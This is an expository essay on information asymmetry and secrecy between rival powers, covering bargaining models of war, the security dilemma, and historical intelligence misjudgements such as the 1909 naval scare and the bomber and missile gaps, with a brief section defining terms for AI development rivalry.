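# Information Asymmetry and Secrecy Between Great Powers: Arms Races, Crises and AI Development

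## The kinds of information rival powers hide from each other

Information asymmetry between great powers exists when one state knows something relevant to their rivalry that the other does not. The hidden fact may be how many warheads it has, how far a laboratory has progressed, or the worst terms it would accept in negotiations. These gaps matter because states arm, negotiate and sometimes fight based on what they believe about each other, and those beliefs are often wrong.

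Rival powers hide the least they will accept in a negotiation. In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington to limit their battleships. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed fleets in the ratio 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan, but Japan held out for 7. On 28 November Tokyo cabled its chief delegate, Admiral Kato, that it wished to avoid a clash with Britain and America and that, if pressed, he could settle for 6. A secret American codebreaking office in New York, run by Herbert Yardley, decoded and translated the message by 2 December. According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, an official American history, Hughes then had only to keep pressing, and Japan gave way about a week later.

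The decoded messages were probably only one reason Japan gave way. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, rates them as of "mixed importance" in *The Black Chamber* (2021), since some reached the negotiators after newspapers had already printed the substance. The American ambassador in Tokyo was also reporting that the Japanese cabinet wanted a treaty, and Japan got a freeze on new fortifications in much of the western Pacific in return for its concession. But the NSA credits the decoded messages with helping to bring Japan down to its minimum. Without the telegram, Hughes would have had to guess whether another week of pressure would win the ratio or wreck the conference.

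Japan's minimum was private information, which is information a state has about its own capabilities, plans or resolve that its rival lacks. After Yardley's office read the cable, the advantage passed to Washington, which now knew Japan's minimum without Japan being aware of it.

### Unknown facts and misread facts

Under shared uncertainty, neither side knows the fact in question, so neither has an advantage. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, points out that only war can reveal the true military balance. Before 1914 all the future belligerents expected a short war, and before 1939 most people greatly overestimated the power of strategic bombing. Spying on a foreign war ministry in 1914 would not have corrected the first mistake, because officials there shared it.

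Misperception, in the narrow sense useful here, occurs when the facts are available and somebody misreads them. Jervis uses the word more broadly, for inaccurate inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudged reactions. Shortly after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. Most British military officials disagreed. Jervis doubts that Vansittart had more evidence than they did, or reasoned better from it. Vansittart himself explained that he "knew the Germans better". More information does not necessarily settle such a dispute, and Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020), in *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem*, warn against confusing the speed and abundance of information with the likelihood of interpreting it correctly.

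These conditions overlap. Trenches and machine guns existed before 1914, and Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that Europe would have been much safer if its leaders had understood the technology they already had. The belief in a short war was therefore partly ignorance and partly misreading. Intentions are also hard to classify, because a government cannot bind its successors or even itself, so the fact its rival most wants to know may not exist yet.

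### Five things a rival may not know

Information that one power lacks about another falls into five kinds:

- How many weapons exist. Robert McNamara, who became American defence secretary in 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union turned out to be in America's favour.
- How good the weapons are. A state that keeps its nuclear missiles on submarines cannot easily tell whether its rival's anti-submarine forces could find them.
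- How far a development programme has got. American officials who argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb did not know how close the Soviet Union was to one.
- What the other side intends. British officials before 1914 disagreed about what Germany wanted, and Jervis thinks historians still cannot be sure which of them were right.
- How much cost the other side would bear. In 1941 Japan's leaders believed that the United States would fight a limited war and accept losing it.

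Numbers, quality and progress are facts about hardware and laboratories that an outsider can sometimes learn through unilateral monitoring, which means watching a rival without its help, using spies, satellites, intercepts or open sources. Cooperative monitoring uses inspections, agreed overflights, sensors or declarations, and needs the rival's consent. Both are harder when there is opacity, meaning that something is difficult to observe, either because a government hides it or because of the nature of the technology. Intentions and resolve are harder to learn by either method because they can't be observed directly and governments have reasons to misstate them. The bargaining model of war starts from those reasons.

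When one state misjudges a rival's resolve, the rival can also come to misjudge the first state's intentions. According to Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Stalin authorised the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950 only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. Western leaders wrongly took the attack as proof that he would run high risks to expand.

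Governments that cannot learn a rival's intentions tend to plan around its capabilities. McNamara (1967), in the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, said that American security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case". He believed the Soviet Union was not trying to acquire the ability to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike, but admitted that he could not be certain. He added that the question was in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate either way. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and by McNamara's figures, delivering 400 of them would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The extra weapons were partly insurance against losses in a surprise attack, but a Soviet planner who also assumed the worst plausible case could hardly have found them reassuring.

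### Open and closed societies

McNamara's speech is a good example of a one-sided gap in information. Anyone in Moscow could learn from it that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 656 more launchers on 41 submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers, about 40 per cent of which were always on high alert. The Soviet government published nothing comparable. In the WGBH interview, McNamara described American information on Soviet force structure at the start of the 1960s as "very limited".

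The imbalance comes from how open and closed societies work. In an open society, the legislature debates the military budget, newspapers compete for leaks, companies report to shareholders, and foreigners travel with few restrictions. In a closed society, the government controls what people print and where they go. The closed state can therefore learn much about its rival by reading, while the open state must spy to learn the same things. The closed state learns about ideas as well as numbers. Jervis thought that even Soviet beliefs about whether nuclear superiority meant anything came partly from the American public debate.

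Open states also keep secrets. Yardley's office in Manhattan drew its pay in cash from a secret payroll and hid behind a firm that sold commercial code books. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the White House persuaded the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* to hold the story until President Kennedy had spoken, which Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr think would be unlikely today. Secrecy also creates problems for closed states. A government that publishes little has little evidence to prove that it is not building something, and opening its sites to inspectors may expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. The second problem is the transparency–security trade-off.

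### Arms races and technology races

In an arms race, each side builds up or develops weapons in response to what it believes the other is doing, so a state can race against a force that does not exist. In a technology race, states compete to be first to a new capability. Counting a rival's existing weapons is little help then, because each side needs to know how far the other's programme has got.

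The American quarrel over the hydrogen bomb turned on that fact and on another one. Advocates of a crash programme held that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, catastrophe "becomes all but certain". Opponents thought the American margin of safety so large that even a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. An agent inside the Soviet programme could have reported on its progress, but not on how much being second would hurt. Theorists who model races treat that harm separately from decisiveness, which is how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that expects a rival's lead to be decisive may even consider a preventive attack, meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. (A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, is a response to a blow that the attacker believes is imminent.)

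### The security dilemma

A race of either sort can happen without an aggressor, because measures one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. This problem is called the security dilemma. Jervis contrasts it with domestic life, where a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only criminals. A navy strong enough to protect Britain's shipping lanes could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

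Jervis uses Rousseau's Stag Hunt to show how states that want the same thing can fail to get it. Hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter ranks the outcomes the same way, from best to worst: hunting the stag together, chasing a rabbit while the others stay at their posts, everyone chasing rabbits, and staying at one's post while another deserts. For states, the equivalents are mutual disarmament, being armed alone, an arms race, and being disarmed alone. Every hunter would rather cooperate, but one who doubts that the others will stay at their posts will desert.

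How much doubt is enough to prevent cooperation depends on the stakes. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 4, defecting while the rival cooperates 3, mutual defection 2 and cooperating alone 0, and let $p$ be the probability that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is then worth $4p$ on average and defecting $3p + 2(1-p)$, so cooperation is the better choice only if $p$ is above two-thirds. If being disarmed alone means destruction, say −10 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 12/13, or about 92 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the higher threshold supports Jervis's claim that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for better evidence.

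Hidden information enters through $p$. When each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, inspection can raise that expectation. Jervis concedes that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee a rival's future intentions, though it does give warning. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because each side can check the other's conduct at every step and loses little if the other cheats.

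Two properties of weapons decide how severe the dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose one side adds 100 units of force and its rival can restore its own safety with 50. The first side then needs only 25 in reply, and the additions die away at a combined total of 200. If each reply has to be larger than the move that provoked it, the series never settles. The other property is whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one, which is a question about information. Land-based missiles can retaliate against cities or destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so even an exact count of them says little about their purpose. Jervis considered the submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s easier to read, because they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were not the main weapon against other submarines. Combining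 the two properties gives four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Europe before 1914 came close. | A dilemma exists, but states can often live with it. Most of history. |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Preparations give warning. | Doubly stable. Both sides rely on submarine missiles that neither can find. |

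Jervis came to resist seeing the security dilemma everywhere. The same hostile act can come from fear or from ambition, he wrote in the Cold War article, and behaviour alone rarely shows which. In a true security dilemma, much of the conflict would have disappeared if each side had known the other's motives or been able to read its archives. Francis Gavin, in *Introduction: The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls his surprise at realising, after three or four readings, that the article concluded the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. If that is right, better knowledge of motives would have left a large part of the rivalry standing. Reassurance is also risky when the other side really is aggressive. Jervis judged that British policy towards Hitler in the 1930s was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but Hitler's Germany was not content with it.

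### Crisis stability

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr explain that nuclear strategists traditionally measured it by how much better off a side would be striking first than striking second. Charles Hermann, in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, adds a psychological condition that each side must remain confident that both still have strong reasons not to attack. That confidence can weaken during a crisis even if neither side builds new weapons. Leaders may discover weaknesses in their own forces, mistake a rival's precautions for preparations to attack (the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 is a much-debated example), or judge badly under stress and fatigue.

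More knowledge does not always make rival powers safer. In the 1950s both superpowers relied on forces so vulnerable that whoever struck first would have an advantage. Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if decision-makers had understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

### Terms for AI

In AI development, rivals can hide which models they have, the models' weights and how they use their computing power. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released, so outsiders may not know that it exists. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it responds. Some developers publish the weights, a practice called open weights, which lets anyone, including a rival government, run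 and examine the model. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run models, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing.

How have gaps in knowledge affected past arms races, crises and arms control between great powers? Which of those gaps already exist, or could arise, between the United States, China and Europe as they develop AI?

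## Why private information can lead to war

Both sides in a war lose lives and money. In principle, they could avoid these losses by agreeing beforehand to roughly the settlement that fighting would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders who foresee the losses still fail to reach such a settlement. Part of his answer is the standard account of how information asymmetry causes war, and most later models are extensions or critiques of it.

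### Why a peaceful deal should exist

Two states, A and B, disagree over how to divide something, such as a territory, whose total value to each state is set to 1. If they fight, A wins with probability $p$ and the winner takes everything. War costs A $c_A$ and B $c_B$. These costs are measured relative to the value of the territory, so a state that cares little about it has high costs even if few of its soldiers would die. On average, war is worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. These add up to less than 1 because fighting is costly. Any division that gives A a share between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$ therefore leaves both sides better off than war. These shares form the bargaining range, whose width is the combined cost of fighting, $c_A + c_B$.

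Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight for the whole sum, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it. Second, leaders do not like gambling, so half the prize for certain is at least as good to them as an even chance of all or nothing (Hitler may have been an exception). Third, the prize can be divided. Most people would doubt this last assumption, since two princes cannot share a throne, but Fearon replies that states can add money or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into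 buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Where governments refuse such deals, Fearon thinks domestic politics is usually the obstacle. Races for a dominant new technology fit the third assumption badly, which is one reason Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model them as contests with a risk of accidents rather than as bargains.

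If a bargaining range nearly always exists, several familiar explanations of war are incomplete. The lack of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they choose something so destructive. Each side may expect to gain more from war than it loses, but that does not explain war either, because a deal could give both sides even more. The security dilemma explains why frightened states arm, but not why they could not negotiate a settlement instead of attacking.

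### A gamble that sometimes ends in war

Private information can fill the gap. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and B is either weak or strong, but only B knows which. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.7 and a strong B with probability 0.4. Fighting is then worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to a weak B and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to a strong one, and B accepts any offer at least that good. A makes one offer, which B either accepts or answers with war. Only two offers are worth considering:

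| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | B accepts and A keeps 0.8 | B fights and A gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| **0.5** | B accepts and A keeps 0.5 | B accepts and A keeps 0.5 |

Let $s$ be the probability A assigns to B being strong. The low offer gives A $0.8(1-s) + 0.3s = 0.8 - 0.5s$ on average, and the generous offer always gives it 0.5, so the low offer is better when $s$ is below 0.6. A weak B accepts the low offer and a strong B fights, so the low offer leads to war with probability $s$. At $s = 0.59$, A still makes the low offer, even though it thinks B is probably strong and the risk of war is 59%. Above 0.6, A makes the generous offer and the risk falls to zero.

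If A knew whether B was weak or strong, it would offer 0.2 to a weak B and 0.5 to a strong one, and there would be no war. If the two types are equally likely, that knowledge would raise A's average result from 0.55 to 0.65 without leaving B worse off. The gain is the war damage that the two states avoid.

In this model, uncertainty about B's strength leads to war only when A and B do not share it. If B were as unsure of its own strength as A is, again at even odds, B would value fighting at 0.35. A would then offer 0.35, and B would accept.

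States can also create an information asymmetry by studying their own strength. In *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), B can pay to discover its strength in private, as real states do through exercises, weapons tests and proxy conflicts. Russia, for example, held its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. Learning can make B less likely to fight. If A offers 0.2, B accepts if it has learned that it is weak, but refuses if it hasn't learned its strength, because it still values war at 0.35. In the model, the risk of war is highest when learning is moderately expensive, because A then can't tell whether B has learned its strength.

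### Why B cannot simply tell the truth

A learns nothing from B announcing that it is strong. If A believed the announcement, it would offer 0.5, so a weak B would make the same announcement to get 0.5 instead of 0.2. Fearon proves that in a more general version of the game, provided A does not pick its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same.

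On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and a bluffing Russia would have issued the same warning. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly he backed Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor to its own Social Democrats or to the British public. For the same reason he avoided asking London directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

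Cheap talk is probably more useful than the proof suggests. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat changes how other states see the sender's intentions and may provoke them to act on that new view. A state that knows this risk and still makes the threat reveals something about its resolve, even if making the threat took no resources.

A signal is more convincing if a weaker or less determined state would not want to send it. States send such signals by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting forces abroad, or making public commitments that would damage their leaders politically at home if broken. Mobilisation is an unusual signal because, as Slantchev points out, it also improves the state's chances in the war it is meant to prevent.

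Such signals may need to be very dangerous to deter bluffing. In a variant of the example, A and B split the difference according to what A believes, so B gets 0.3 if A thinks it is weak and 0.6 if A thinks it is strong. B can mobilise, which carries a risk $r$ of starting the war. A weak B that bluffs by mobilising gets 0.6 if war does not come and 0.2 if it does, or $0.6 - 0.4r$ on average. Bluffing is worse than admitting weakness only if $r$ is above 0.75. A strong B would still mobilise at such odds, because it would otherwise receive a bad offer and fight anyway. A signal that was much harder for weak states to send than for strong ones would work much better, but states in a crisis don't always have one. This is why Fearon thinks that costly signals cannot in general remove the risk of war, and may sometimes increase it.

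A state may also be unable to prove that it has a military advantage without losing that advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance, provided it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to well over 100%, partly because Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia and knew how far its own barely tested army had improved. Japan was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have reduced its chance of winning by explaining how it planned to win.

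Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, puts more weight on states' motive to hide their strength than on the difficulty of proving it. He notes that soldiers and leaders have often found easy and credible ways to display their strength, but that many states that could do so still prefer to hide it for an advantage on the battlefield. China secretly sent troops into North Korea in late 1950, which gained it surprise but gave up whatever chance an open deployment had of stopping the American-led advance.

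### Uncertainty that states create by arming in secret

In Fearon's model, B's strength is given. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) starts with two states that have no private information. Each chooses how much to arm, then they bargain, and if the bargaining fails they fight. In a large class of such models, states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

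A small change to the worked example shows why. Let B start out weak and become strong by secretly spending 0.15 on arms. If A were sure that B had not armed, it would offer 0.2, and B would do better to arm and fight, which is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer 0.5, and B would do better to save the money and take the offer. Neither choice is stable if A can predict it. In the stable outcome, B arms with probability 0.6, which leaves A indifferent between its two offers, and A makes the low offer half the time, which leaves B indifferent about arming. War then breaks out with probability 0.3. The probabilities describe how unsure a well-informed rival has to remain, and do not mean that governments set their defence budgets at random.

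*Investing in Failure*, by Meirowitz and Ramsay, restates the 2008 result: when arming is hidden, war is possible in equilibrium if and only if states arm unpredictably. The chance of facing a strong rival therefore depends on what arms cost and on how both sides expect the bargaining to go. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) points out that the danger of war deters states from entering disputes. Institutions that make disputes safer weaken this deterrent, and may encourage states to arm.

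### Attacking a programme nobody has seen

In Meirowitz and Sartori's models, the arms are ready before bargaining begins. But most weapons take time to build, and a rival that suspects a programme may attack before it is finished. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this kind of preventive attack. A target state decides whether to invest $k$ in weapons that would strengthen it in the next period. If it invests, its rival detects the programme with probability $d$. There are no false alarms. The rival then either makes an offer or attacks.

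Let $G$ be what the rival would lose in later bargaining if the programme succeeded, discounted because the loss lies in the future, and let $C$ be the combined cost of a war now. (The rival bears all of $C$ in this model, because in peace it makes the offers and keeps everything that the two sides save by not fighting.) If the rival has detected the programme, attack pays when

$$G > C.$$

If it has detected nothing, it must still allow for a probability $\pi$ that the target is arming unseen, and attack pays when

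$$\pi G > C.$$

A lack of evidence therefore does not protect the target if the rival fears a large enough shift in power. With $G = 0.4$ and $C = 0.2$, the rival attacks whenever its suspicion exceeds 50 per cent.

When the rival can see everything, there is no war. Either the programme is too small to be worth attacking, or the certainty of attack deters it. When detection is imperfect, the target compares its gain from an undetected programme with the price, and stays unarmed only if $(1-d)G \le k$. Otherwise both sides end up gambling. The formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix, with the same $G$ and $C$ and a programme that costs 0.1, give these results:

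| Chance of detecting a programme | Target arms | War | Share of wars in which the target had not armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | – |

The numbers are invented and the probabilities of war are absurdly high, but the pattern is interesting. Better detection quickly reduces the number of mistaken wars. It does much less to prevent war overall until the target no longer gains by arming, when the danger suddenly disappears. As detection improves towards that point, a lack of evidence becomes more reassuring, so the rival attacks less often without evidence and the target arms more often. In a more detailed model, the drop would probably be more gradual. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the usual example of a mistaken preventive war. Monitoring could in principle prevent such mistakes, but Coe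 and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may endanger the state that accepts it.

The rival could instead pay the target not to arm. When Debs and Monteiro repeat the game indefinitely, such payments sometimes keep the peace. But they also make attacking more tempting, since an attack would disarm the target without them, and in some cases even very patient states cannot reach a deal.

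### Commitment problems as the deeper cause

War can also break out when neither side has private information. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 a year, and each values next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's, so that holding all of it forever is worth 10. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, but A is growing stronger, and from next year B's chance will be 0.4. War costs B 2, so fighting now is worth 7 − 2 = 5 to B. If B waits, from next year A can offer it as little as war would be worth to B by then, which is 4 − 2 = 2, or 0.2 a year. Even if A gives up the whole territory this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to B, so B attacks now.

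Both states would prefer a lasting compromise, but A cannot bind itself to honour one after it grows stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. He argues that B fights because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it never expects A to attack. A large first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. If attacking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war, at least one side would gain by breaking any division of what is in dispute. Fearon doubts that the advantage has ever been so large, even in 1914, but a smaller one still narrows the range of deals that would hold.

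Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that commitment problems explain more than private information does. Fighting reveals each side's strength and determination, so a war caused only by private information should end once both sides have learned these things, yet some wars last for years after that. Britain's path to war in 1939 also supports Powell's argument. British leaders did not fight in the mid-1930s, when they were much less sure of Hitler's aims, but went to war in 1939 after concluding that no concession would satisfy him. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and also argues that commitment problems are the greater danger.

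Powell's argument is persuasive about long wars, but less so about how hidden weapons programmes lead to attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival fears a shift in power that the target cannot credibly promise to forgo, which is a commitment problem. Yet the same shift causes no war if the rival can watch the programme, because the threat of attack then deters the target from pursuing it. Commitment problems and private information also worked together in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, a commitment problem that made them readier to risk a war. But at the start of the crisis they still seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria have its way, a misplaced hope that came from not knowing Russia's resolve.

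### Whether rational optimism can cause war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". In the $100 example, if both people are sure they would win, each values the fight at $80, so no split can satisfy them both.

It is harder to explain how two rational leaders could hold such beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities, so they can differ only if they have private information. Even private information may not explain the difference. Fearon cites a 1976 result by the mathematician Robert Aumann that rational people cannot knowingly "agree to disagree" about how likely something is. A general who is confident of victory and sees that the enemy is equally confident should wonder whether the enemy knows something he doesn't.

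In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue that mutual optimism, where both sides are optimistic about their chances in a war, cannot cause war between rational states. They assume that war happens only when both sides prefer it to a settlement and both can see it coming. Each side then learns from the other's readiness to fight, and at least one should prefer to settle. Slantchev and Tarar objected that this gives each side a veto over war, although one state can attack another that would rather negotiate. When Fey and Ramsay drop the veto, wars start in a wide variety of circumstances, including some in which both sides are pessimistic about their chances. Mutual optimism is then never necessary for war and sometimes not sufficient.

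None of this weakens Fearon's argument much, because the argument does not depend on mutual optimism. In the worked example, if A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak and B is in fact strong, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.55 and B puts its own at 0.6. Together they are slightly too optimistic. After subtracting the costs of fighting, though, war is worth 0.45 to A and 0.5 to B, so by their own estimates both would still prefer a division that gave B 0.52. A makes the low offer anyway because it hopes that B is weak. Two states can even agree on the odds of victory and still fight, if one misjudges the costs the other is willing to bear.

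Fearon questions how often private information about military power matters. If it mattered often, leaders facing a stubborn rival should sometimes conclude that the rival is stronger than they thought and that they are less likely to win. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their views of a rival's resolve. He allows that disagreements about strength may arise more often because strength is hard to calculate than because states keep secrets. If so, better intelligence would help less than his model implies.

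The theory is also hard to test. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objects that uncertainty is present before peaceful settlements as well as before wars, so an observer cannot use it to predict which will follow. The worked example supports his point. At even odds A makes the same offer every time, and whether war follows depends on B's type, which A cannot observe and an outside scholar usually cannot either. The theory can predict that war becomes more or less frequent as the information changes. Gibilisco and colleagues describe a test of this kind by Tchaouchev (2025), who studied the spread of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century. Early uncertainty about how well cannon worked increased conflict, and later demonstrations on the battlefield reduced it by making different states' beliefs more alike.

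## Misjudging the size of a rival's forces

Historians can now compare what governments believed about a rival's forces with what the rival had. In three well-documented scares, a power that was ahead became convinced that it was about to fall behind. Britain did so in the naval scare of 1909, and the United States did so over the "bomber gap" of 1955–57 and the "missile gap" of 1957–61. Secrecy made all three scares possible, but it does not always lead to overestimates. In the 1960s the United States underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have.

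### The naval scare of 1909

Before 1914, Britain aimed to have more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined. HMS *Dreadnought*, completed in 1906, had made older battleships obsolete, so naval strength now depended on the number of ships of the new type, called dreadnoughts. Germany normally built to a timetable published in its naval laws. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, used this timetable to forecast that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, against Britain's 18. In late 1908 it received reports that German yards were starting ships ahead of schedule, and it raised its forecast for Germany to 17 and thought 21 possible. Germany actually had ten that spring, according to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*.

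The reports themselves were largely right. Captain Heath, the naval attaché in Berlin, learned that German yards had received orders about six months early. The Schichau yard in Danzig would not let him in, so the Admiralty relied on Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers. The yard turned Dawson away too, but he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw workers building the keel of a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp, which made Germany's heavy guns and much of its armour, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year. At the end of March Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, admitted to the German parliament that he had promised two contracts early, but said he had done it to get a better price.

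The British Admiralty wrongly assumed that German battleships begun early would be finished early. In July 1908 the director of British naval intelligence estimated, from the size of the German shipyards and Krupp's new workshops, that Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year and finish each in two and a half to three years. The Admiralty put Britain's own maximum at six a year. German yards in fact took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship. British visitors had seen excellent machinery, but they knew little about the German navy's constant design changes, its late inspections, or the monopoly that delivered armour plate behind schedule. According to Hansard (1911), the official record of Parliament, Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, said the Admiralty had also taken Germany's larger first payments as a sign of faster building, when the ships were actually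 more expensive.

Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. For 1909 the government asked for four, with the power to order four more if Germany was speeding up. McKenna corrected his forecast on 29 March, thirteen days after announcing it, but in July the government decided to build the extra four anyway. In Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* (1909), McKenna pointed to new Italian and Austrian battleships, and said Germany had started eleven large ships in three years and Britain eight. Two years later an MP asked why Britain was still building up to twenty dreadnoughts rather than sixteen if the forecast behind the extra four was wrong. McKenna replied, according to Hansard, that the answer was too long for a parliamentary question.

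### The bomber gap

The American scare of 1955 began at that year's Soviet Aviation Day display, which featured a new jet bomber, known in the West as the Bison, that looked comparable to the American B-52. The same ten Bisons apparently flew past several times in different formations, so observers thought they saw at least twenty. Analysts assumed there might be forty, since some of any air force's planes are always under repair. The ten were probably every Bison built by then, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

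In March 1956 the American intelligence agencies forecast that by mid-1959 the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, a slower turboprop bomber. They admitted that they lacked the evidence to estimate the planned size of the force with confidence, so they reasoned from what Soviet leaders would need. They argued that the Soviet Union would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces and would build bombers because missiles would not be ready in time. The argument was sensible, but Soviet leaders were unhappy with the Bison and put their effort into missiles. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, puts the Soviet heavy bomber force at no more than 150 aircraft, plus 50 used as tankers.

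Photographs corrected the error. In July 1956 the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons at any of them. The CIA's estimators had forecast about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in service by mid-1957, but by May of that year they believed there were only 35–45 Bisons and 30–40 Bears, according to the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). The forecast for 1960 fell from 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers in the 1957 estimate to 100–200 in the 1958 estimate, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

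The scare pushed the administration to speed up production of the B-52, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. U-2 photographs later allowed the White House to refuse the Air Force's requests for still more, according to *Metz, France*, a page on the U-2 flights. The public argument lasted longer because the CIA released its lower figures without revealing their source. Secrecy about the U-2 thus helped the overestimate of Soviet forces persist in Congress.

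### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States in about half an hour. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Until then American analysts had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", they brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and forecast up to 500 missiles by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union actually had four.

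The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), reports that the CIA had its specialists in Soviet broadcasts study such claims, and that a CIA paper that June accepted mass production as a fact.

Other evidence suggested the opposite. In November 1958 a panel of weapons experts had predicted 20 to 30 more Soviet test launches by the following July, but by August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash effort. There had also been a long pause in testing. CIA, Army and Navy analysts thought the missile had problems, while Air Force analysts argued that it worked and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it.

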